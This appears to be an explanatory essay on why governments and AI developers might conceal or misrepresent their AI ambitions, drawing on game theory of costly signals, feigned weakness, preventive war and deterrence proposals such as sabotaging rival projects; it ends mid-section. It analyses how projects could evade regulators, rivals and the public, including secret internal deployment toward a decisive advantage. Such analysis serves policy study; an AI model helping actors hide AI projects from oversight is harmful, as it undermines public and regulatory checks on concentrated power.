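# Why powerful actors might hide or disguise their AI ambitions

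## What does it mean to hide or disguise an AI ambition?

Strategic concealment means hiding an activity, a capability or an aim because others would act differently if they knew of it. Suppose a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) tells the public that it builds medical tools, and it does sell tools that work. Inside the company, engineers are also using their best model to design its successor, which the directors expect to give them power over whole industries. The company has told customers nothing false about its product, but regulators, competitors and quite a few of its own staff would act differently if they knew about the project and what the directors expect from it.

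The directors have an AI ambition, which is an aim to gain influence or control through transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the balance of economic, political or military power on a large scale, though writers have never agreed on where that threshold lies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Holden Karnofsky's requires a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Michael Horowitz's requires only AI that goes beyond a narrow task and stops short of superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. Allan Dafoe's covers "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and it suits questions of concealment best because it includes power. The technology need not resemble a human mind. Gruetzemacher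 and Whittlestone note that nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy without spreading through the economy as electricity did. An AI system that could do little except break into computer networks might have a similar effect, and its owner might well want to keep it secret.

The most extreme ambition is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, add that the holder must be able to keep this position indefinitely. They are very unsure whether AI can make this possible, because the holder would have to meet a set of demanding technical conditions to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a bearable level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence,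 or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), suggest that very advanced AI might overpower rivals who have only current systems and still fail against rivals who are slightly behind. A decisive advantage would then depend on whether anyone can open a wide lead, perhaps through an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

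A developer has something to gain from secrecy even if the advantage its rivals worry about is out of reach, because a government may take preventive action based on a mistaken fear. Preventive action means using sabotage, attack, regulation or seizure to stop a project before it succeeds.

### Existence, capability and purpose

An actor can hide that a project exists, how capable its systems are, or what they are for. It can hide any one of these without hiding the others.

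A government might announce that it means to lead the world in AI, release models that anyone can test, and still keep a data centre secret. Patell and Guest treat hidden data centres like this as a separate problem for anyone checking a rival's promises. Even if inspectors were satisfied that every system they knew about was harmless, they would still have to rule out systems they did not know about, which could mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country.

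A company can be famous, and its founders can say openly that they want to build AI that surpasses people, while it hides what its newest model can do. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the author guesses that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when the public hears of it. A delay of that length need not come from a wish to hide anything, since testing a model takes time. The essay also predicts that leaders will stretch the delay on purpose once their model can automate their own research. Using the model for that research would be internal deployment, which is a developer's use of an AI model inside its own organisation, whether or not it releases the model.

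The medical developer hides its purpose. Outsiders know that the company exists and may have a fair idea of how good its models are, but they don't know what the directors mean to do with the successor. Purpose is probably the hardest of the three to check, because a data centre draws electricity and testers can score a model's answers, while an intention may leave no trace beyond a few conversations.

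Actors can seek power through AI without hiding it, and many do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". One may dislike these aims, but they were stated openly.

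Rendall and colleagues do not see China obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The qualification is fair, because China could have a secret plan to do so. But a country with no such plan would look the same, so the lack of a public declaration is not evidence of a secret plan.

### Silence, misdirection and pretence

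Actors also differ in how they hide things. Some four centuries ago, the English statesman Francis Bacon distinguished three degrees of concealment in *Of simulation and dissimulation*. In secrecy, a man gives observers no evidence of what he is. In dissimulation, he gives signs and arguments that he is not what he is. In simulation, he "industriously and expressly feigns and pretends to be, that he is not". Bacon thought secrecy leads almost inevitably to dissimulation, because people question a secretive man until they learn as much from his silence as from his speech. A company has the same problem when a legislator asks whether it is automating its own research. Declining to comment will sound like a yes, so its witness may change the subject to something like hospitals.

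Feigned benevolence is a form of simulation in which an actor claims public-spirited aims it does not hold, to win support or avoid resistance. The phrase has no settled technical use. Patell and Guest describe a similar idea when they write that an aggressive state could "feign restraint", wait until it holds a decisive advantage and then break its word. The actor must not hold the aim *at the time of claiming it*, a demanding condition that excludes many cases that look similar.

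### What falls outside the definition

Trade secrecy is the practice most similar to strategic concealment, and the two sometimes overlap. A firm that guards its training methods is keeping them from people who would copy them, but officials and customers can still know what the product does and what it is for. The two overlap when the firm also uses confidentiality to withhold a fact that officials would act on, such as a model's skill at designing weapons. A genuine claim of commercial confidentiality can serve both purposes.

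Security against theft is easier to justify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, and report that observers generally place these companies at level 2 or 3 on a security scale whose levels 4 and 5 are far harder to reach. A developer that locks up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) is only being prudent. But it can guard the weights and still disclose what the model can do. The AI Futures Project essay proposes a compromise in which the public knows the capabilities of the latest systems, outside scientists can study them and criticise the developer's case that they are safe, and terrorists still have no access to the weights. The author concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks people tend to exaggerate this harm. Whether or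 not that is right, a developer that cites theft as its reason for hiding *capabilities* needs a further argument.

People and institutions usually have mixed motives. A founder may want to cure cancer, make a fortune, and do both before an old colleague does. A founder who mentions only curing cancer in speeches gives an incomplete and rather flattering account, but does hold that aim. The founder is feigning benevolence only if the stated aim does not affect the founder's decisions at all. Outsiders seldom find out whether it does until the aims conflict and the founder has to choose.

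An actor's aims can also change after it states them, so a broken promise does not prove deception. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts it as deception when politicians promise popular policies and go back on them in office. One of its examples is US president Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1964 that he was not about to send American soldiers to a war on the far side of the world, not long before he escalated the one in Vietnam. Johnson may have expected the escalation when he spoke, or he may have meant what he said and later changed course. Only evidence about his intentions in 1964 could settle which. Patell and Guest call this kind of change "type shift". It can happen because new officials replace those who leave, and because those who stay may come to want more as more comes within reach. People who relied on the promise can end up as badly off as if the speaker had lied,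 but an investigator would find no lie, because the speaker meant the promise when making it.

Self-deception is a less clear case of hiding. The AI Futures Project essay describes leaders of a secret project who are motivated to think that they have taken no huge risks and that the safety techniques they approved were sound. Such a leader tells the public what he believes. Self-interest has distorted that belief, and what he says may be badly wrong, but he is not hiding a different belief.

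Finally, some people want to win because they sincerely think everyone will be better off if they do. The essay's author once held a version of this view, thinking that the best way to keep bad people from seizing power with AGI was to make sure good people got there first. The author has since dropped it, partly after concluding that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power in the chaos. Sincere and insincere people can also spread the same message. Rendall and colleagues judge that some promoters of the American narrative that China is racing for superintelligence probably believe it, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat. They do not sort named individuals into the two groups, which would require a different kind of evidence.

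Someone who seeks power in the sincere belief that it will benefit the public may be just as dangerous as someone who only pretends to believe this. The difference still matters in practice, because a critic who shows that the plan would harm the public gives the sincere believer a reason to stop, but not the pretender.

### Why asking does not settle it

All these cases are hard for outsiders to tell apart because actors have private information, meaning they know things about their own abilities or aims that others do not. Game theorists call the hidden characteristic an actor's "type". In the situation Patell and Guest study, a state's type is how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage over its rivals.

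The sale of a used car illustrates the remaining terms. Only the seller knows whether the car is sound. "It runs beautifully" is cheap talk, a statement that costs the speaker nothing, whether true or false, so owners of good and bad cars both say it. Now suppose a seller can raise the price by $1,000 by promising to pay for a year's repairs. The owner of a sound car expects repairs of $200, so offering the guarantee leaves them $800 better off. The owner of a faulty car expects repairs of $3,000 and would end up $2,000 worse off. Only sound cars will come with guarantees, so a buyer can tell the cars apart by looking for one. The guarantee is a costly signal, an act that reveals something about an actor because actors of another kind would lose by doing it. Game theorists call it separation when the two kinds of seller behave differently in this way.

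Now suppose the guarantee raises the price by $5,000. The owner of the faulty car gains $2,000 by offering it, so every seller offers it and the buyer learns nothing from it. This is pooling, in which sincere and insincere actors behave alike.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals a little differently, as statements or actions that will cause the sender political, reputational or financial loss if it fails to keep its word. The car example shows that the loss has to be large enough to deter a pretender, and a pretender may be willing to accept heavy losses to gain control through transformative AI.

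### Who hides, and from whom

The actors in question are states, companies, and leaders or factions inside either, and they do not necessarily share an aim. CSET notes that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their motives may differ from those of the state where they are based. Foreign observers do not always make this distinction. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. A company that says little about its plans may therefore look from abroad like a government with a secret programme. Knowledge may also be uneven within a company. AI Futures Project expects that at first only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what an AGI could do, so their colleagues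 would be deceived as well.

An actor that disguises its AI ambitions may fool some audiences without fooling others. These audiences include rivals, regulators, the public, employees and the actor's own government. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, hid it from Congress partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, and according to the essay, Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did.

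The essay also describes how the leaders of an AI project might enlist the president to help hide it from others. If an employee exposed a project the president didn't know about, the White House might shut it down. But if the leaders had already told him about it and asked for help keeping the technology from China, he would be inclined to see the employee as a traitor. Part of the government would then be helping to conceal the project from the legislature.

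## What does a powerful actor gain and lose by hiding its AI plans?

Strong actors often do better when others know how strong they are. A government that could prove it would win a war could usually get much of what it wanted without fighting, and its opponent would avoid a defeat. Hiding strength therefore needs an explanation, and the classic one comes from the political scientist James Fearon.

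In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that ignorance alone can't explain why rational states go to war. He considered two states that dispute $100 and would each lose $20 by fighting. If each is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 gives both of them that much. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would value war at only $30, and both would prefer many divisions of the money to fighting. Rational leaders can disagree about the odds because each side has private information about its own forces. But since each leader also knows that the other side has secrets, both could disclose what they know, arrive at the same estimate and settle. If they fight because they disagree about the odds, something must be stopping them from talking honestly.

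Fearon argues that states mislead each other because each wants to avoid war but also wants the larger share. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions. The Soviet Union purportedly had the same fighter planes circle back over its military parades so foreign observers would count them twice, according to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A state may instead hide its strength if showing it would invite an attack or spoil a surprise. It may also hide how willing it is to fight, to avoid looking like the aggressor.

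An AI developer can have all of these motives at once, because it deals with several audiences. It would like investors to think its models are ahead of everyone else's and regulators to think the same models are nothing to worry about.

### What secrecy prevents

The most ordinary reason to hide a breakthrough is that competitors would work harder if they knew about it. Fearon thought this kind of concealment plausibly contributed to wars, but said nobody had worked out its logic. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) later worked out much of it, starting from a puzzle about the Korean War.

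In the autumn of 1950 American commanders had to decide whether to push on into North Korea, and China wanted to stop them. China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers across the border. They hid by day, and if a unit had to march in daylight, any man who didn't freeze when an aircraft appeared could be shot. In late November the American command had over 440,000 troops and thought it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". It attacked, and the Chinese shattered the offensive. Surprise helped China once the fighting began. But if China's aim was to keep the Americans out, it should have let them see the army, because hiding it made the fighting much more likely.

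In Slantchev's model, a challenger, who may be strong or weak, demands a share of a prize. The defender can accept or refuse. If she refuses, there is a war, and she can buy extra arms before fighting. Slantchev assumes that the extra arms are worth buying only against a strong challenger. Suppose, for example, that arming costs her 15% of the prize and cuts a strong challenger's chance of winning from 80% to 50%, and a weak one's from 40% to 30%. Arming then improves her chances by 30 percentage points against a strong challenger, which is worth the cost, but by only 10 against a weak one, which is not. If she believes he is strong with probability *q*, she arms when 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) is greater than 0.15, which means when *q* is above one in four.

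A strong challenger who can keep his opponent's suspicion below that level will fight with an 80% chance of winning instead of 50%. To do so he has to ask for no more than a weak challenger would, so he gives up the better settlement he would get if she accepted a larger demand. Slantchev shows that a strong challenger will sometimes make the large demand and sometimes copy the weak one, and calls these outcomes "feint equilibria" in a draft of *Feigning Weakness* (2009). So an opponent who sees no costly signal can't conclude that the other side is weak. It also follows that democracies may do badly in a crisis, because they find it hard to conceal their resolve.

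In an AI race, the equivalent of the extra arms would be emergency spending on chips and researchers. A developer that expects to compete to the end regardless of what it says would prefer its rivals to feel comfortable. The analogy is weaker where a rival might give up. If a second-placed company would quit once it learned how far behind it was, the leader gains by showing its results. Feigning weakness makes sense when rivals would respond to bad news by trying harder, as a government probably would if it thought its security was at stake.

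The case for hiding a project is stronger if rivals might also try to destroy it. Fearon gives the example of Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, and the Russians might have offered one had they known the true odds. But Japan could not convince them without revealing its plan of attack, because they had no reason to believe a mere boast about the quality of its army. A developer whose lead comes from a new training method has a similar problem, because the best evidence of its lead would help others catch up.

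*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines a state that can make itself much stronger by investing in arms. If everyone can see the investment, the rival's threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the investment can go undetected, the state may be tempted to gain that strength by finishing in secret and presenting the rival with a *fait accompli*.

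The rival can work this out too, and may strike without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro give the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. Suppose, for example, that a hidden weapons programme would do the rival 100 units of harm, and that an attack certain to stop it would do the rival 10. The rival should attack once it thinks the programme is more than 10% likely to exist. If better weapons reduce the harm from attacking to 5, the threshold falls to 5%, and 19 out of 20 countries suspected at that level have no programme. Secrecy therefore protects a project only as long as it doesn't arouse suspicion, and a country known for secrecy may be attacked even if it has nothing to hide.

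At home, a developer that reveals its AI plans risks intervention by regulators and legislators. Officials need facts to justify an inquiry or a new rule, so a developer that withholds those facts at least gains time, which can be enough to avoid restrictions. If a company discloses a system only after hospitals and banks have come to rely on it, legislators have to take something away from voters to restrict it. A year earlier, they could have restricted it with little disruption.

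Governments have hidden plans from their own public for a similar reason. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany backed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. According to Fearon, Bethmann Hollweg expected disclosure to make Germany look like the aggressor, which would turn British opinion against him and risk losing the support of the Social Democrats at home. But because he was hiding the plan, he avoided asking London directly what it would do in a war. The British foreign secretary may not have realized how badly Germany needed a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was much harder to turn back. Similarly, a company that hides a project from a regulator can't ask whether the regulator would allow it, and may spend billions before finding out.

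A company also has to consider that the state may take over. Its government may have the power to put officials in charge of its laboratories, forbid it to sell to certain customers or seize its computers, which no competitor can do. A government would do so if it believed the company was about to acquire something no private owner should have, so a company that wants to keep control has reason to understate its progress. Doing so is a considerable risk, because a government that discovers the project late will learn both that the company is powerful and that it can't be trusted. This may be why the leaders in the AI Futures Project essay confide in the president early.

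Hiding a project also helps protect it from theft, because a thief who has never heard of it doesn't know whose network to break into or which files matter. Even learning that a method works helps other laboratories decide which of many uncertain approaches to fund. But secrecy probably works least well against foreign intelligence services, the thieves a developer should fear most. They have agents and patience, and Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy.

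### What a hidden strength cannot do

A weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, introduce this problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the country is attacked, but tells no one about it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that the former US national security adviser Henry Kissinger described deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by the opponent's belief in both, so without that belief there is no deterrence. A state with a secret AI system that could disable an enemy's air defences would get no concessions from that enemy until it used the system or revealed it.

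Could the state simply announce what it has and keep the details to itself? Fearon shows why this tends to fail: the announcement is cheap talk, so a rival will demand just as much after hearing it as before. He lists five common ways for a state to send a costly signal instead:

- building weapons
- mobilising troops
- signing alliance treaties
- supporting troops in a foreign country
- making a public commitment that would be politically expensive to break

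Most of the ways an actor can make itself believed work only if others can see them, so an actor that commits itself to secrecy will have few left to use later. Fearon notes that a rising state may end up fighting a war just to show how powerful it has become.

An actor that hides its strength also has a harder time winning allies. Holmes, who teaches maritime strategy at the US Naval War College, points out that people and societies tend to side with likely winners. During the Cold War, Soviet designers crowded the decks of their warships with missiles, guns and antennae, while American ships carried missiles in silos inside the hull. The American ships looked unimpressive even though their technology was far superior. Similarly, a country deciding whether to build its public services on American or Chinese AI will judge by the models it can try, so a better model kept secret won't persuade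 it.

For a company, the more immediate losses are money and people. Investors can't value what they can't inspect, so they will offer less or ask for a larger share. The company can show them its best model in private, but then more people know about it, and investors talk to one another. Secrecy also makes recruiting harder, because good researchers want to work with the strongest models and colleagues, and many want credit for their discoveries. A company that can't tell them what it has must compete on salary. If it misrepresents the work to recruit them, it will soon have employees who know the truth and resent being misled.

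If a company hides the model itself, its largest loss is customers, because a model deployed only internally brings in no sales. Internal deployment may speed up the company's research enough to outweigh the lost sales, and a company that expects an intelligence explosion might well accept the loss for that reason. Other companies would run short of cash, and would also miss what they could have learned from millions of users about how the model fails.

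States can bear these losses more easily, because they can raise taxes and order people to keep quiet. States and companies are therefore likely to hide different things. A state can hide that a project exists. A company that depends on investment and sales has to show much of what its models can do, but it can more easily hide what its directors plan to do with the next one, because customers rarely need to know. Telling investors one story and regulators another is easier still, but the deception can be exposed if someone compares the two.

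Secrecy also causes problems inside a government. According to Green and Long, the United States restricts knowledge of its most secret programmes so tightly that few officials know about all of them. Even in classified war games, planners may have to take it on trust that a weapon exists and will work, which one American war-gamer called "magic pixie dust". They can hardly work out a sensible strategy for using it. Holmes adds that a force that never practises with a weapon under realistic conditions will probably use it badly, and that the weapon may not work at all. The same would apply to an AI system that only a handful of people had tested, on problems they chose themselves. These problems are separate from any effect secrecy might have on safety in an AI race.

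### When a secret is worth showing

Hiding and revealing capabilities both have drawbacks, so a state will presumably do some of each. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said of American policy in 2016, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." That leaves open which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that states in a long peacetime competition can benefit from revealing what they call clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their value once an adversary learns of them. For example, a trick for disabling a missile may stop working once the enemy learns of it and repairs the flaw. Most earlier scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long predict that a state is more likely to reveal one if it has or could develop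 another way to do the same job, and if the adversary would struggle to counter it. Their main test is the history of American efforts to track Soviet submarines, which they find confirms the prediction.

The examples in their 2017 article illustrate the two conditions. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Americans kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily and the Americans had no substitute. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the Americans had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence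 forces were slow and powerful enough to resist an expensive change to their communications.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft technology was real while misleading them about how it worked. As late as 1988, the Central Intelligence Agency had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Holmes recommends the same approach and thinks China follows it with its new destroyers, whose quality foreigners find hard to judge.

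AI can provide both capabilities that lose their value when revealed and capabilities that stay useful. Suppose a model has found 50 unknown flaws in the software of a rival's power grid. The list is a clandestine capability that could quickly become useless if revealed, because the rival could fix every flaw within weeks of seeing it. The model's general skill at finding flaws can stay useful, because the rival can learn that the skill exists and still be unable to fix flaws it hasn't found. By Green and Long's reasoning, the owner should hide the list and might gain by demonstrating the skill, perhaps on software that no particular actor owns.

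This reasoning mainly considers the countermeasures an adversary might take. Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, a published reply to Green and Long, raised the risk that technology will spread. For AI, that may be the greater risk. After a convincing demonstration, the rival and every other country or company watching can try to build the same thing. A stealth bomber is hard to copy even for someone who has seen one fly. An AI capability is easier to copy if it came mostly from an idea than if it came mostly from years of investment in computing, and outsiders often can't tell which. When a single idea accounts for most of the lead, the risk of spread is a strong reason to stay silent.

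### The choice in numbers

A simple calculation with invented figures can combine the gains and losses. In this example, a government or company wants to complete an advanced AI project. Others may stop it, and even if they don't, it may fail for technical or financial reasons.

| Way of running the project | Chance that others stop it | Chance that it succeeds if they don't | Overall chance of success |
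|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| In secret, with moderate losses | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| In secret, with heavy losses | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |

Secrecy is the better choice when the losses are moderate, because the project has less money and fewer good researchers but escapes most of the interference. If the losses are larger and the chance of success in secret falls to 0.3, the project does better in the open. Secrecy and openness are equally good when that chance is one third.

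The result is just as sensitive to how others treat open projects. If they stopped only a quarter of them, an open project's probability of success would be 0.375, and even the moderately burdensome kind of secrecy would no longer be worth it. Punishment also matters. Suppose success is worth 100, and an actor caught hiding a project loses 60 through sanctions or prosecution, while one stopped in the open loses nothing. Secrecy is then worth 36 minus a tenth of 60, or 30, the same as openness at the original stopping rate. This assumes that the actor wants the project to succeed whatever others do, and that it knows the probabilities. A leader who badly underestimates the chance of exposure will hide a project that should have stayed in the open.

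### Threatening the projects one can see

The most prominent proposal for preventing a dash to superintelligence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence described by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. The paper argues that sabotage is easy enough that the great powers already face this deterrent, whether or not they have said so.

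The LessWrong essay uses the other half of Fearon's theory, about promises, to explain why rivals might carry out such a threat. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier agreement without being punished. According to the essay, a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. Its rivals would then have to rely on its goodwill, and might prefer to attack first.

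A threat like this can encourage hiding. Suppose the project in the table costs 20 to run and success is worth 100. Run openly, it is worth 10 (30 minus 20), and run secretly with moderate losses, it is worth 16. If rivals then sabotage 80% of the projects they can see, an open project succeeds one time in ten and loses 10 on average, so nobody runs one, but the secret project is still worth 16. To deter secret projects, the rivals would have to find and stop more than half of them, or more than a third if secrecy involved heavy losses.

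Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states use espionage to find threatening projects, and transparency and inspections to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones. In the example, espionage raises the chance of stopping a hidden project, and inspections let rivals leave a harmless, open one alone. Both are needed, because if rivals attack whatever they can see, a developer with harmless plans has as much reason to hide as one with dangerous plans.

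How well espionage would work depends on what there is to hide. The LessWrong essay notes that analysts can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but find it much harder to learn from a distance what is running inside. A state under threat of sabotage can therefore leave its computers in plain view and say that they run weather forecasts. According to the essay, spies inside the leading project would give a rival a decent knowledge of its capabilities and plans. That is plausible, but deterrence would then depend on a few people whom the other side is trying to catch. Debs and Monteiro's result also implies that if sabotage is easy and effective, a rival has less reason to wait for good evidence, and more of its attacks will hit projects that were what they claimed to be.

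*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the belief driving a race, that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, also gives the other side a reason to start a war before it loses. It describes the two governments as facing a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back but will race if it doubts that the other is holding back. It concludes that they should cooperate to control development. If the paper is right about what governments want, the incentive to hide is much weaker than it appears from the numbers above, because a government that prefers mutual restraint gains by showing that it has no secret project. But it may be unable to show this, and a government that would rather win has good reason to make the same claim.

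Openness also helps only if what it shows is reassuring. The LessWrong essay's author expects that shared knowledge of AI capabilities would on balance make war less likely, but admits that it could make war more likely if a country learned that its adversary was further ahead than it had thought. Japan could at least have used a frank disclosure in 1904 to get a better settlement, if Russia had believed it. But a state that disclosed it was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would be telling its rivals that they had very little time left to attack.

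## Why would a self-interested actor present its AI plans as a public good?

An actor that can't hide an AI project can still influence what people think the project is for. This is easier than hiding a data centre, and it can win active help, which people can't give to a project they don't know about.

This deception also differs from most of the bluffing that Fearon studied, because the actor understates its conflict with others instead of exaggerating it. According to Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, states that bargain over something they both want each try to look as if their aims clash badly, because a state that seems ready to fight gets a larger share. A state that wants to be left alone tries to make its aims look compatible with those of others, which Yoder calls reassurance. Yoder argues that a state has reason to attempt this only if the other side is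 unsure of its aims and can protect itself in ways that hurt the state, and only if the state is not so greedy that it would rather take what it wants now and accept the consequences.

AI developers' claims to serve the public probably follow the same pattern. Developers have the most reason to make these claims to people who can still obstruct them. Patient developers who expect to be much stronger later have the most reason to make them falsely.

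### What each audience can offer

Few people know how to train the most capable AI models, and many of them would refuse to help someone who openly wanted to rule. Suppose that 200 researchers would each accept $800,000 a year for work they thought good for the world, but would want $2 million to help a founder seize power. A public-spirited image then saves him $240 million a year, and it makes the project possible if the researchers would otherwise refuse at any salary. But people who join for the mission expect the company to pursue it. They also read internal documents, which makes them the people best able to expose a founder who recruited them under false pretences.

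Regulators have little time and wide discretion, so they tend to inspect the companies they distrust first. They may also accept a voluntary commitment from a company they like when they would impose a rule on another. A trusted company can also argue that restricting it would only let somebody worse get ahead, but that argument works only on legislators who already think the company is better than its competitors.

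Hospitals and universities share data more readily with a project they expect to cure diseases, and a local government may help it get land and electricity. Donations are especially useful to someone who wants control, because investors ask for shares and perhaps a seat on the board, while donors often ask for neither.

Rivals can offer only inaction, but a developer that fears sabotage or a faster race may value that more than anything else. Rivals are also likely to be the hardest audience to convince, because they would lose the most if they trusted the developer and were wrong.

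Sincere developers also want all this help, and they describe their plans in much the same words, so a public-spirited image is no evidence that a developer is pretending to be benevolent.

### When everyone makes the same pledge

Suppose that any developer can freely pledge to use its AI for the benefit of all, and that 70% of developers mean it. A legislature has to decide whether to support a developer with cheap electricity and light regulation. Supporting a sincere developer is worth 2 to the public, and supporting an insincere one is worth −3. If the legislature thinks a developer is sincere with probability *p*, the expected value of support is 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 60%.

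In this outcome, called pooling, every developer makes the pledge because one that refused would look insincere. The legislature learns nothing from the pledge and is still 70% confident that each developer is sincere, so it supports them all and is wrong 30% of the time. The public gains an average of 0.5 per developer, compared with 1.4 if the legislature could tell which developers were sincere and support only those.

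The legislature in this example knows that three pledges in ten are false, but supporting everyone is still its best option given the information it has.

Now suppose that only half of developers are sincere. Everyone still pledges, but supporting a developer would now leave the public worse off by 0.5 on average, so the legislature supports nobody. This rightly denies support to the insincere developers, but it also denies it to the sincere ones, so the public loses the benefit of supporting them.

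Because support ends when confidence falls below 60%, a small loss of trust can have a large effect. If a scandal at one company lowers confidence from 61% to 59%, every other company loses its support too. Sincere developers therefore have a strong interest in a pledge that insincere ones would find burdensome. The pledge would not have to deter every insincere developer. If half of developers are sincere, deterring just over a third of the insincere ones would raise the sincere share of those pledging above 60%, and support would return.

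Audiences differ in how sure they must be of a developer's sincerity before they support it. An idealistic researcher might want to be 80% sure, while an investor who cares only about returns may not mind either way. As trust in a developer falls, its most scrupulous supporters would probably leave first.

### Good behaviour while the stakes are low

An audience could ignore a developer's pledges and watch how it behaves. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when behaviour can build trust between states. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He applied it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

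*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) reports a laboratory test of a version of his model. Two players meet twice, and each time both choose whether to cooperate or defect. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects against a cooperator. A hostile player gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it defects against a cooperator, so it gains more from exploiting a partner than from working with one. Either kind gets nothing if both defect, and loses 1 if it cooperates while the other defects. The stakes of the first meeting can be smaller or larger than those of the second.

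Suppose that two-thirds of players are benign, that everyone is expected to cooperate at first, and that the first meeting is 40% as important as the second. A hostile player that defects immediately gets 0.8, but its partner then knows it is hostile and defends itself. If it cooperates at first, it gets only 0.4, but it then has a two-thirds chance of exploiting a benign partner for 2. This brings its expected total to about 1.7, so it cooperates and waits. If the first meeting is instead twice as important as the second, waiting yields about 3.3 and defecting immediately yields 4, so the hostile player defects and reveals itself before the second meeting.

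Kydd reached the optimistic conclusion that some level of first-round stakes will attract benign players and put off hostile ones, however little trust there is at the start. The lower the trust, the smaller the stakes have to be. Both kinds of player lose the same amount when a partner exploits them, but only hostile players give up a gain by cooperating, so benign players are always more willing to take the risk.

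This is less reassuring for AI. In the settings that Yoder and Haynes tested, where between a third and two-thirds of players were benign, hostile players should reveal themselves every time only if the first meeting is at least four-fifths as important as the second. Control of transformative AI might be worth far more than anything a developer can gain today by breaking its word. A developer that wanted such control could publish its research and keep its smaller promises for years, and consider this a small sacrifice. An audience could learn more by trusting the developer with something nearly as valuable as that control, but if the developer betrayed that trust, the damage would be nearly as bad as a betrayal over transformative AI itself.

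The laboratory results support the mechanism but suggest that Kydd was too hopeful about its strength. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game repeatedly for small sums. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so a partner could infer very little from cooperation. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85%, but they cooperated less often. Low trust also did more harm than it should have. When only a third of players were benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar differ from heads of government, but Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and many players who would have been glad to work together still ended up in conflict.

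### Cooperation by a rising power

Kydd's players are equally strong in both rounds. Yoder considers what happens when one side is growing stronger, as an AI developer might if its models began to improve quickly.

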